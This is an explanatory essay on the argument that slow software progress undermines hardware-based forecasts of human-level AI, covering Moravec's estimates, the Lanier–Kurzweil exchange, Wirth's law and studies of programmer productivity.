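# Software engineering's productivity record as evidence against hardware-driven AI timelines

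## What is the software argument against hardware-based AI forecasts?

The software argument is an objection to a common way of predicting when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence. Some forecasters have estimated when a computer as powerful as the human brain will become affordable, and predicted human-level AI for that date or soon after. Critics reply that every computer needs a program, however fast it is, and that people write programs slowly and with many mistakes, so forecasters cannot get the date from hardware trends. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised this objection against the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). The philosopher David Chalmers and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later made their own versions.

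### Moore's law and the hardware-driven forecast

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the first version in 1965. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. He projected that the number of components on a chip would double every 12 months and reach 65,000 by 1975. That year Moore, by then at Intel, revised the rate to a doubling every two years. In 2024, one company unveiled a chip with 4 trillion transistors, according to Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'*.

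Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law with the condition that cost rises only minimally. This condition is what matters to AI forecasters, because if a chip holds twice as many transistors for nearly the same money, a given amount of computation costs roughly half as much. Forecasters often use "Moore's law" loosely to mean the falling price of computation itself.

A hardware-driven forecast combines that price trend with an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) began with the retina, whose computing power he could estimate from robot vision programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take about a billion instructions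 a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought nobody would use such a machine to imitate one person, and that humanlike machines would make economic sense at a price of $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Extending this trend, he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

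Errors in the brain estimate change the forecast date for the hardware fairly little, even though the estimate looks like the shakiest part of the argument. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons instead and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. A hundredfold error shifts the date by less than seven years if the price of computation halves every year, or by about thirteen if it halves every two years.

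The step from cheap hardware to working AI is easier to dispute. Carl Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, summarized the reasoning of Moravec and others: processing power beyond that of the brain will become inexpensive within several decades; people will probably develop the software within two decades after that; so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, noted that critics usually dispute the second claim, about how soon the software will follow.

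Moravec did have evidence that AI progress depends on hardware. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed near 1 MIPS and the field made little progress. After 1990 their machines doubled in power every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read print, recognised speech and steered vehicles across country began to work. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* had suggested that human equivalence might come by the next decade. It did not, but ordinary AI researchers had not received the extra computing power either, so we cannot tell from the failed forecast whether hardware or software was the obstacle.

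The economist Robin Hanson doubted that Moravec's success stories were a fair sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they expected processor speed to limit progress in those fields. They had picked problems where they thought the program needed more knowledge, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on such problems to follow processor speed. Moravec replied that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", but granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more of it.

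### The four premises

The software argument takes up Hanson's doubt and generalises it. It has four premises:

1. General AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. People must write that software.
3. Their productivity grows slowly.
4. No tool will soon change that.

The conclusion is that hardware trends alone are not enough to predict when AI will arrive. Each premise depends on a different kind of evidence, so a finding that weakens one may not affect the others.

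| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| General AI needs software as well as hardware | Whether AI programs improve when they simply run on faster machines |
| People must write that software | How AI built from hand-written rules has fared against AI that learns from data |
| Their productivity grows slowly | Measurements of programmers' output over decades; the record of large software projects |
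| No tool will soon change that | What earlier programming tools achieved, and what AI systems that write code achieve now |

Hardly anyone disputes the need for software. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, went further and thought the computers of his day were already powerful enough. According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, McCarthy believed only theoretical breakthroughs were missing and joked that they would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. In the 1998 commentary, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch called speed "just one necessary condition". He cited the fifth-generation computer project, whose promoters had advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform. Not much had come of it, he wrote. Sandberg later made the cruder point that hardware capacity had risen a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer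 science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. This comparison can only be suggestive, because nobody has a scale for measuring a billionfold improvement in intelligence. Sandberg also acknowledged that better hardware had helped a good deal in chess, text processing and computer vision.

In his paper, Moravec replies directly to the claim that people must write the software. He observed that finely hand-crafted programs gave the best results at 1 MIPS, but that at 100 MIPS a program could weigh so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable settings, that learning procedures chose the settings better than "the overburdened programmers" could. His example was software for reading printed text. In the late 1980s, such programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces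 from examples. If that pattern holds generally, faster hardware reduces how much software people have to write, so the slow growth of their productivity matters less.

The two remaining premises concern ordinary software engineering. People usually support them by citing Fred Brooks, who argued in 1986 that no single development would raise programming productivity tenfold within a decade. Paul Allen's version of the argument relies instead on the pace of research. According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, Allen listed three sources for the missing software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. He judged each unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts found the list less controversial than the claims about speed, and remarked that knowing progress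 is slow and the distance is long is not enough to rule out arrival by a particular date, which would require measured rates.

### Why the slower input sets the pace

Slow progress in software holds back fast progress in hardware only if the two are complements, meaning that more of one yields little without more of the other. If a bus company doubles its fleet but hires no drivers, the extra buses stay in the depot, because the number of drivers now limits how many services it can run.

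If every advance in AI requires hardware and software in fixed proportion, the slower-growing of the two limits AI's growth. Suppose that hardware performance doubles every two years while programmers' output grows by 4 per cent a year. After ten years, hardware is 32 times better, but the software supply has grown by only about half, and so has AI. Doubling chip speed again would add nothing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies this idea, which he calls "weak links", to the whole economy. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

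Inputs can also be substitutes, so that plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Chess is the standard example. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and its builders did not claim it was intelligent. Where a human player uses judgement, it used raw speed, along with a library of openings and endings and some tuning by grandmasters. To the extent that general AI resembles chess, hardware can substitute for insight, and the software argument is much weaker.

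In a 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec imagined 1,000 AI researchers with ordinary workstations, who would have brain-equivalent hardware in year 20. If their funders dismissed all but ten and spent the savings on supercomputers, the remaining ten would have that hardware in year 14. But Moravec did not believe ten people could get through the necessary trial and error, so even he treated researchers and machines as complements at the extremes. Hanson replied that the model needed a "production function", a formula giving the rate of successful trials for any mix of machines and people.

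Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how readily computing and staff can replace each other in modern AI research. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024, as wages rose and computing became cheaper. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. When they counted raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58, implying that the two were easy to swap. When they instead counted the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, reasoning that bigger models need bigger tests, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

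These results rest on only 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that research always used one third as much computing as training. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right. This leaves a gap in the software argument, since all four premises could be true and cheap computing might still make up for scarce human effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whether a bottleneck exists likewise depends on how complementary the inputs are.

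### Three meanings of "software progress"

People who dispute whether software improves slowly often confuse three quantities. Programmer productivity is the amount of useful software people produce per unit of work. Program speed is how quickly the finished software runs on a given machine. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a given result.

A ready-made library may raise a programmer's productivity by letting them write a sorting program in minutes instead of a day. If the library includes layers of code that the task does not need, the program may run more slowly than a hand-tuned one. A better sorting method can cut the work for a million items from about a trillion steps to about 20 million, regardless of who writes the program or what machine runs it.

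The software argument assumes that programmers' productivity grows slowly, and only evidence about that productivity bears directly on the assumption. Wirth's law, the saying that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster, is about running speed. A word processor may be slow because its programmers used cheap hardware to save their own time, in which case their productivity went up. Progress in algorithms can even be evidence against the argument. Cunningham and colleagues, who measure algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed to train a system to a given level, estimate that the computation needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A doubling of efficiency every two years would give a factor of about 11 over the same period. Gains on that scale can bring AI earlier than a hardware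 forecast implies, even if programmers write code no faster than before.

### A weak and a strong conclusion

Some critics of hardware-driven forecasts conclude only that human-level AI will arrive later than the forecasts predict, while others conclude that faster hardware will not bring it at all.

Most of the critics hold the weak version of the argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote that software was the biggest bottleneck, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware extrapolation was "not a good guide". He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the probability of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Allen also tied his claim to a date. Lanier is harder to classify. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could outpace software's problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements",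 which someone might one day make, but he also asked whether the difficulty was intrinsic to software.

The four premises do not establish the strong conclusion. Productivity is still growing, though slowly, and the claim that no tool will *soon* speed it up allows that a later one might. To establish the strong conclusion, a critic would have to show that some necessary part of the software will always be beyond people, their tools and machines that learn.

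The weak conclusion is also compatible with a sudden arrival of human-level AI. Sandberg argued that if the software comes early, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and further growth will have to wait for better chips. If the software comes decades after the hardware, far more computing power will be available than one such system needs, so its owners could run many copies at once, or run it very fast, from the beginning. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and expected it to make a late breakthrough more sudden and dangerous than an early one.

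## What did Lanier and Kurzweil disagree about in 2000 and 2001?

Lanier and Kurzweil agreed that computers would keep getting faster and that speed alone would not produce human-level AI. They disagreed about how quickly software was improving and whether people would have to program an AI's abilities by hand. Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* appeared in 2000 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. Kurzweil replied in July 2001. The manifesto also covers consciousness and Darwinism, but Lanier asked readers to judge his point about real computers separately.

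### Why Lanier expected software to lag

Lanier wrote that before computers could design their own successors, people would have to write the software that starts the process, and that people had given no evidence that they could. His main reason for doubt was that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", he wrote, and so it "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". One wrong character can stop a program of a million lines from running.

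Brittleness also makes old programs hard to change, because newer programs depend on their exact behavior. Programmers call these old programs "legacy code", and Lanier called the problem "lock-in". In his 2006 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, *The Gory Antigora*, he gave the computer file as an example. Ted Nelson, who invented linked digital content, and Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, both wanted one large field of data that wasn't divided into files, but Unix, Windows and the Macintosh all came out with files. So much software now depends on files that Lanier found it easier to imagine physicists giving up the photon than programmers giving up files.

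A larger program contains more legacy code and more places where parts from different origins can conflict. If any two parts can conflict, a program with 10 parts has 45 possible conflicts and a program with 100 parts has 4,950. Programmers could spare their successors some of this trouble by planning ahead, but Lanier argued that Moore's law leaves them too little time, because faster processors push companies to revise their software sooner.

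Lanier also complained of a "reverse Moore's Law", another name for Wirth's law. He admitted he was being a little unfair, because speech recognition and translation had got better, but he thought the core techniques of programming had not kept up. He himself had spent much of his twenties trying and failing to make software that was not brittle, according to a 2001 profile in Metroactive. The programming language he developed for virtual reality often crashed.

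### The laptop index

Lanier's best-known example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. The indexing took an hour around 1990 but ran overnight by 2000, even though his laptop was far faster by then.

Part of his explanation was that many methods need disproportionately more work as the data grows. Suppose a computer holds 1,000 times as much data as its predecessor and runs 1,000 times as fast. The work in a quadratic method, such as one that compares every item with every other, grows with the square of the data. The method now needs 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times as many steps, so even on the faster computer the job takes 1,000 times as long as before. The table compares this with slower rates of growth, for data that increases from a million items to a billion.

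| How the work grows | Increase in work | Time for a job that once took an hour |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the data (linear) | 1,000 times | 1 hour |
| Slightly faster, as in good sorting methods | about 1,500 times | about 1.5 hours |
| With the square of the data (quadratic) | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 hours, or about 42 days |

Indexing is closer to sorting than to comparing every pair, so this arithmetic probably explains little of the night Lanier lost to indexing. His other explanation fits better. Disks had grown faster than the connections that carry data to and from them. If a disk holds 80 times as much and its connection is only 10 times as fast, reading everything takes eight times as long, however fast the processor is.

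This may not apply to AI forecasts. Lanier's index slowed down because his files multiplied along with his computer's speed. A forecast of when computers will match a human brain has a target of fixed size. A problem of fixed size takes a fixed number of steps, even if that number rises steeply with size, so hardware that keeps doubling will eventually be fast enough. Kurzweil added that the brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so its methods cannot depend on impossibly long calculations. Steep scaling is a greater obstacle to an AI method that needs more and more data to improve.

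### Layers that change fast

Lanier expected some of his colleagues to reply that only one part of a computer has to change quickly. Even on a machine stuck with Linux, they would say, someone could run a neural network that grew with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the operating system.

His answer was that software comes in layers, as living things do. An operating system changes slowly, which lets the applications on top of it change fast. But in every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer could quickly write a new Java applet (a small program inside a web page), but it would look much like every other applet written in a hurry.

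Lanier suggested that this might be an inherent trade-off, but he supported the idea only with examples and gave no reason why it should always hold. Computers themselves fit the idea poorly, because an unchanged processor can run a chess program one minute and a payroll the next, which is a large change in a fast layer.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people immersed in a technical problem to underestimate how fast their field will move. He recalled the biochemists of 1985 who doubted that anyone could sequence the human genome in 15 years, having just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At that rate the whole genome would have taken 10,000 years, but if output doubled every year, the work would be finished in the fourteenth. The comparison is too favorable to AI, because a doubling rate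 gives a completion date only when the amount of remaining work is known. The biochemists knew how much of the genome remained, but nobody knew how much software AI still needed.

Kurzweil disputed that software is brittle by pointing to software that helps land aircraft and software that monitors patients in critical care. Both were complex and hardly ever failed, and he knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused. These examples are good evidence that complex software can be reliable, but Lanier's claim was narrower. He argued that people could not make complex software that was both reliable and easy to modify, and could only approximate it at great expense. Landing software does one well-defined job, and its makers spend heavily on testing every change.

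Kurzweil doubted that old computers had been more responsive, and invited Lanier to try a day's work on one. He argued that delays persisted because users wanted more functions each time the hardware improved, and that faster processors would soon have removed the delays if users had been willing to keep the functions they had. He also asked why lock-in had not stopped the internet from expanding, since the internet also depends on an enormous infrastructure.

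Kurzweil then offered speech recognition as a measure of progress. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, which needed three hours of training, could not follow continuous speech and was not very accurate. In 2001, $50 bought one with 100,000 words that followed continuous speech after five minutes of training. These figures reflect better methods, faster processors and a bigger market, so we cannot use them to measure how productive the programmers were. Econlib (2010), an economics site, also quoted the writer Robert Fortner's finding that the accuracy of speech recognition had stopped improving in 2001, short of human performance. It began to rise again around 2010, when researchers adopted deep neural networks.

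### Six years against one

Kurzweil accepted that programmers' productivity grew more slowly than hardware performance, but he insisted that it too grew exponentially. From his forty years of developing software, he estimated that it doubled about every six years, while the processing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. He said that his teams of three or four people did in a few months work that 25 years earlier would have taken a dozen or more people a year or more.

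The example roughly supports the estimate. Three people working for three months is 9 person-months, and twelve people working for a year is 144. That is a sixteenfold gain, or four doublings in 25 years. But this is one manager's memory of his own projects, which is much weaker evidence than measurements across many firms would be.

If we accept both of Kurzweil's rates, they support Lanier's argument. Over 24 years, hardware doubles 24 times and becomes about 16.8 million times better, while software productivity doubles four times and becomes 16 times better. Hardware's improvement factor is therefore about a million times larger. If AI needed the two in fixed proportion, nearly all of the hardware improvement would go to waste.

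Kurzweil therefore needed a source of software that did not depend on programmers' output, and he looked for it mainly in the brain. He expected neuroscientists to work out the brain's methods region by region and engineers to copy them. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. When Watts used these models as the first stage of a speech recogniser, the recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier ones could not do. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all of the several hundred brain regions within thirty years.

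Kurzweil also relied on what he called self-organising methods, which include neural networks and genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm makes random variations on a solution and keeps the best. The programmer writes a fairly simple procedure, and the system develops complex behaviour that the programmer could not have predicted. Kurzweil argued that such a system could grow more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic.

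Kurzweil cited the size of the human genome as evidence. He estimated that it holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it gives rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections. Listing those connections would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. Instead, the genome sets up a process that begins with a good deal of randomness, and experience then organises the result. This is a strong reply to the idea that people would have to write a mind line by line. It suggests that a short program can be enough, though it doesn't show how long people will take to find one.

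Kurzweil also corrected the dates that Lanier had attributed to him. He expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. His forecast therefore allowed ten more years for software, and Lanier was wrong to treat it as a simple extrapolation of Moore's law. The ten years rest on Kurzweil's expectations for brain research. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argued in 2005 that the resolution of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year. The ten years cannot have come from his estimate of programmers' productivity, which would only have tripled in that time.

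Lanier wrote *Postscript Re*, in Lanier (2000), after hearing Kurzweil speak. He granted that computers were getting bigger and faster but said it did not follow that computer science was improving exponentially too. He asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves, and observed that dinosaurs had once been growing larger as well. Kurzweil answered that size is not always an advantage to an animal, whereas cheaper computing always is. His answer explains why people keep trying to make computing cheaper, but it does not address Lanier's distinction between quantity and quality.

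### Replies from Dyson, Dennett and Rodney Brooks

The historian George Dyson thought that bad code would help to bring AI about. *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000) reproduces most of his reply. Dyson recalled that early computers ran correct programs on unreliable parts, and that the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to build reliable systems from such parts. He argued that running bad code on good hardware was equivalent to running good code on bad hardware. Crashing programs would push engineers towards methods that tolerate faults, like those of molecular biology, where a molecule finds its partner by matching a template rather than by using an exact address.

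The two cases are less alike than Dyson suggested. Von Neumann's remedy was to use several copies of a part and take the majority result. If each of three parts fails independently 1 per cent of the time, two or more fail together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But three copies of a faulty program all fail on the same input, so the majority result is still wrong.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether Lanier was claiming that the people he criticised had an impossible dream, or that they might succeed and others should refuse to follow them. Dennett thought the most coherent reading lay between these two, namely that they were wrong but that taking them seriously could produce something else that was evil. A mailing-list message by Du Pasquier (2002) quotes Dennett telling Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism". According to the same message, though, Dennett dismissed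 hopes of imminent physical immortality as a fantasy that underestimated the complexity of life, so he too rejected some of the timetables that had provoked Lanier.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then director of MIT's AI laboratory, objected to a different step in Lanier's argument. (He took no part in the "No Silver Bullet" debate, which Fred Brooks began.) Lanier had argued that people make bad software look intelligent by adapting to it, as when they borrow money they do not need in order to please a credit-rating program. He concluded that AI was an intellectual mistake. In *Flesh and Machines*, Rodney Brooks (2002) allowed that the complaint about bad software might be valid, but said that the conclusion did not follow, because people's willingness to put up with poor programs does not prevent anyone from writing a good one.

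Brooks also disagreed with Kurzweil. He agreed that computers would match the brain's power within a couple of decades but, according to Kurzweil's *Review of Flesh and Machines* (2002), claimed that Kurzweil had no prescription for the software. Kurzweil again pointed to brain research. Brooks suspected that AI lacked some mathematical idea about living systems, which he called "the juice", and doubted that more computing power would be enough without it. He did notice one case that counted against his view, Deep Blue. It was much the same kind of program as one from the mid-1960s that examined a few hundred chess positions a second, but it was so much faster that it seemed to Kasparov to have a plan.

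Brooks also considered whether neural networks might need five layers of artificial neurons where researchers then used three. He thought this was perhaps a vain hope, since someone would probably have found a better setting by then. Researchers later got far better results from deeper networks, along with more data, more computing power and improved training methods. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Brooks still distrusted the reliance on computation, and in *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor* (2019) he compared what Moore's law had supplied to "crack cocaine". Lanier had complained in 2000 that the same law made researchers complacent.

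### Is biology brittle too?

In his 2006 essay, Lanier argued that software is brittle in a way that DNA is not. Evolution can proceed by small steps because a small change to DNA usually has little or no effect on the organism, whereas a small change to a program too often causes a crash from which the programmer learns nothing. He wrote that as long as software stayed brittle, there would be "a huge dampening effect" on any rapid takeoff. He called the nature of software the "wild card" and accepted that the extreme future he had sketched as a farce would become possible if someone removed the brittleness.

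Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open-source software, disputed Lanier's biology in *Reply to Lanier*, published in Cato Unbound. A single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects. He argued that people think of biology as robust because most of its failures die unseen in the womb. He also called lock-in a myth, arguing that a monopolist has to keep raising prices until its customers find it cheaper to leave. Linux and Mac users had far less trouble than Windows users, which suggested to Raymond that making software robust was a difficult engineering problem rather than a mystery.

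Lanier's reply, in Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation*, made his claim more precise. He wrote that the number of deadly mutations did not matter as long as enough small changes had small effects for a species to adapt, but that software did not meet this condition. He thought repairing digital systems might take centuries.

This version of Lanier's argument is better than the one he made in 2000 because he names the property that software lacks. Neural networks do have this property, since a small change to one of a network's weights normally makes a small change to its output. Training works by making many such changes in the direction that reduces the error. Kurzweil's self-organising methods therefore met Lanier's condition for adaptation, whether or not the finished networks are robust in use.

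### How the predictions had fared by 2026

Kurzweil's date for hardware was about right by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but too early by Kurzweil's own. In 2020 a $700 graphics card could perform about 30 trillion arithmetic operations a second, so $1,000 of such hardware came within a factor of three of Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate was 20,000 trillion, several hundred times what $1,000 would buy.

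Kurzweil's date for software has not arrived yet, but it looks far more reasonable now than it did to his critics. In 2025 a language model convinced most judges in five-minute text conversations that it was human, although Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test requires two-hour interviews. Lanier had written that computers would not become semi-autonomous engineers in the next half-century if the past half-century of software was any guide. Halfway through that period, AI agents were rewriting programs of more than half a million lines.

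Kurzweil's timetable has held up better than the reason he gave for it. AI developers built language models by training large neural networks on text, without reverse engineering the brain. Neuroscientists completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, in 2024, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Kurzweil had said that copying the brain was not the only way, and the self-organising methods he mentioned second turned out to matter most.

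Lanier's worst prediction was a "planet of helpdesks", where another twenty or thirty years of Moore's law would leave almost everyone maintaining computers. His fast-layer argument also held up poorly. Neural networks learned to translate, write programs and hold conversations while the operating system beneath them stayed much the same, so a fast layer changed a great deal without having to rewrite the slow one first.

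Lanier was right that some layers of software change slowly and that ordinary software is brittle. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Engineers still keep neural networks in files and run them on Linux, and coding agents do much of their work at the Unix command line, which he had been complaining about since 1978.

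## Has software improved more slowly than hardware?

The complaint that software lags behind hardware combines the claim that programs waste the speed of new machines with the claim that programmers produce little more per hour than they used to.

### Wirth's plea for lean software

Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the programming language Pascal, complained about wasteful software in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995). He wrote that a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory around 1970, but the program editors of 1995 needed 100 times as much. He thought their basic job was still to insert, delete and move text, even with windows and icons. Intel's main family of processors had become 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, and Wirth thought modern software would be unusable without hardware gains on that scale.

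Wirth credited the law named after him to Martin Reiser, who had written a book about one of Wirth's systems. Wirth quoted it partly as a joke, and warned that people state such laws in terms so general that they are "neither provable nor refutable".

He blamed bloat mainly on time pressure. The first product on the market usually beats a better one that arrives later, so programmers patch a clumsy design when they should be simplifying it. Vendors also add almost any feature that customers ask for, and every customer gets all of them. Fast processors and cheap memory make the bloat harder to notice.

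Wirth's remedy was to leave features out. Between 1986 and 1989 he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, a complete system with windows, a file system, networking, a compiler and editors. Its core took up less than 200 kilobytes, and users could add modules as needed. Oberon is good evidence that bloat is avoidable, but its basic system displayed only text, and most computer buyers wanted pictures and icons.

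### Typing on a fast computer

We can test Wirth's law by timing the same job on old and new machines. In *Computer latency* (2017), the programmer Dan Luu measured how long computers take to show a typed character on the screen. He filmed them with a high-speed camera and timed the delay from when the key began to move until the screen finished changing. An Apple IIe from 1983 took 30 milliseconds and a PowerSpec G405 from 2017 running Windows 10 took 200, according to results reprinted by The Mac Observer. In *Keyboard latency*, Luu gives typical ranges of 30 to 50 milliseconds for computers of the 1970s and 1980s and 100 to 200 for modern ones. One exception is the Symbolics 3620, an expensive 1980s workstation, which the research lab Ink & Switch lists at 300 milliseconds.

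For this job, Wirth's law is usually true even when taken literally. But heavy computation causes little of the delay. When Luu raised one machine's screen refresh rate from 24 to 165 times a second, the delay fell from about 140 milliseconds to 50 with the same processor, because the system held each new image for about two and a half refreshes before showing it. Keyboards also add delay. The Apple IIe checked its keys 556 times a second, while many modern keyboards do so only 100 to 200 times. Most of the remaining delay comes from programs waiting for one another, which a faster processor does little to shorten.

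Luu also found that much of the complexity behind the delay is useful, such as by letting many programs share one machine. And modern computers do far more work per second than old ones. His tests are strong evidence that designers neglected response time, but they don't show that software used up most of the gains in hardware.

### A program that ran 50,000 times faster

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) gives a better illustration of wasted speed. It argues that transistors cannot get much smaller, so further gains in computer performance will have to come largely from software, algorithms and chip design. Its best-known example is a program that multiplies two grids of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023), by co-author Tao Schardl, lists the running times of successive versions on the same machine.

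| Version | Running time | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 seconds (nearly 6 hours) | |
| Java | 2,387 seconds | 8.8 times |
| C | 1,156 seconds | 2.1 times |
| C, with the loops reordered | 178 seconds | 6.5 times |
| The same, with compiler optimisation switched on | 55 seconds | 3.3 times |
| Fastest parallel version | about 0.4 seconds | about 140 times |

Python is slow here because it interprets each instruction while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine code beforehand. Reordering the loops lets the processor read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. The fastest version divides the work among all the processor's cores, reuses numbers while they are still in the fastest memory, and performs several multiplications with one instruction. Every version does the same 69 billion multiplications, so none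 of the gain comes from a better mathematical method.

The total gain is more than 50,000 times, or between 15 and 16 doublings, which would take about 31 years under Moore's law. The slow program therefore wastes nearly all of the machine's capacity, but programmers can put that capacity to use without waiting for better chips.

They can make this gain only once, though. The fastest version already reaches about 40 per cent of the machine's theoretical peak, so it could run at most 2.5 times faster. Most programs have less to gain, because few consist of a single calculation this regular. AI developers have already made much of this gain, because most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication and developers use libraries that specialists have tuned.

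Programmers often have good reason not to make programs as fast as the hardware allows. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, calls performance the "currency of computing" because programmers can give up some of it for programs that are clearer, easier to test or easier to move to another machine. The Python version of matrix multiplication takes a few minutes to write, while the fastest version requires detailed knowledge of the processor. Slow programs can therefore be a by-product of higher productivity, so we have to measure productivity growth separately from program speed.

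### Three ways to measure programmers' output

Companies can count the hours that programmers work, but it is much harder to say how much software they produced.

The simplest measure of productivity is lines of code. It penalises good tools, because a programmer who does a job in 100 lines of a powerful language seems less productive than one who needs 500 lines of a weaker one. The result also depends on which lines and hours are counted. According to Reifer (2017), in *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century*, counting comments and blank lines can raise the total by 20 to 40 per cent. Leaving the early stages of a project out of the hours raises measured productivity by 40 to 60 per cent. A team can also appear more productive by releasing its software with more defects.

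Function points are an attempt to count what a program does for its users. An analyst adds up its inputs, outputs, stored files and connections to other systems, giving more weight to the complicated ones. The total doesn't depend on the programming language, and Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, call function points the "least bad alternative". But two programs can have the same number of function points even if one is much faster, safer or easier to use. The count also gives little credit for difficult calculations, which is a serious weakness when applying it to AI.

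Economists use price indices instead. They divide spending on software by an index of its price to estimate how much software people bought. If a new version costs the same as the old one but is twice as useful, the index should fall by half. If it falls by less, the estimate of output will be too low. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, cite work arguing that the official US index understates the fall in price in this way. The problem is worse for programs that firms write for themselves, since these have no market price. Statisticians have often valued them by the cost of writing them, which in effect assumes that an hour of programming always yields the same quantity of software. An index built on that assumption cannot be used to measure whether programmers became more productive.

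The closest official figures cover a much wider industry than software. Coyle and Hampton report that output per worker in Britain's information and communication sector grew less than half as fast in 2008–2019 as in 1998–2007, but still faster than in any other sector. These figures include telecommunications, where official prices have also been unreliable.

### Growth rates before AI tools

The best long-run estimate from function points comes from Finland. Premraj and colleagues analysed 602 projects from 1978 to 2003, mostly in banking, insurance and other business software. Programmers delivered 0.177 function points an hour in projects from 1978 to 1994 and 0.233 in those that began between 1997 and 2003. This is a rise of about a third, or 2 to 3 per cent a year, depending on which years are used to represent each period. Productivity rose fastest in the 1980s and early 1990s. Companies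 volunteered the projects in return for a discount on access to the data, so the sample was not random. Differences between companies explained 26 per cent of the variation in productivity, while the year explained only 8 per cent.

Reifer compared productivity, measured in lines of code, in American projects from 2000 and 2010, using 1,000 projects from 93 organisations for the later year. Productivity rose over the decade by 31.8 per cent in commercial software and 17.1 per cent in defence software, or about 2.8 and 1.6 per cent a year. The data are private, so outsiders cannot check them.

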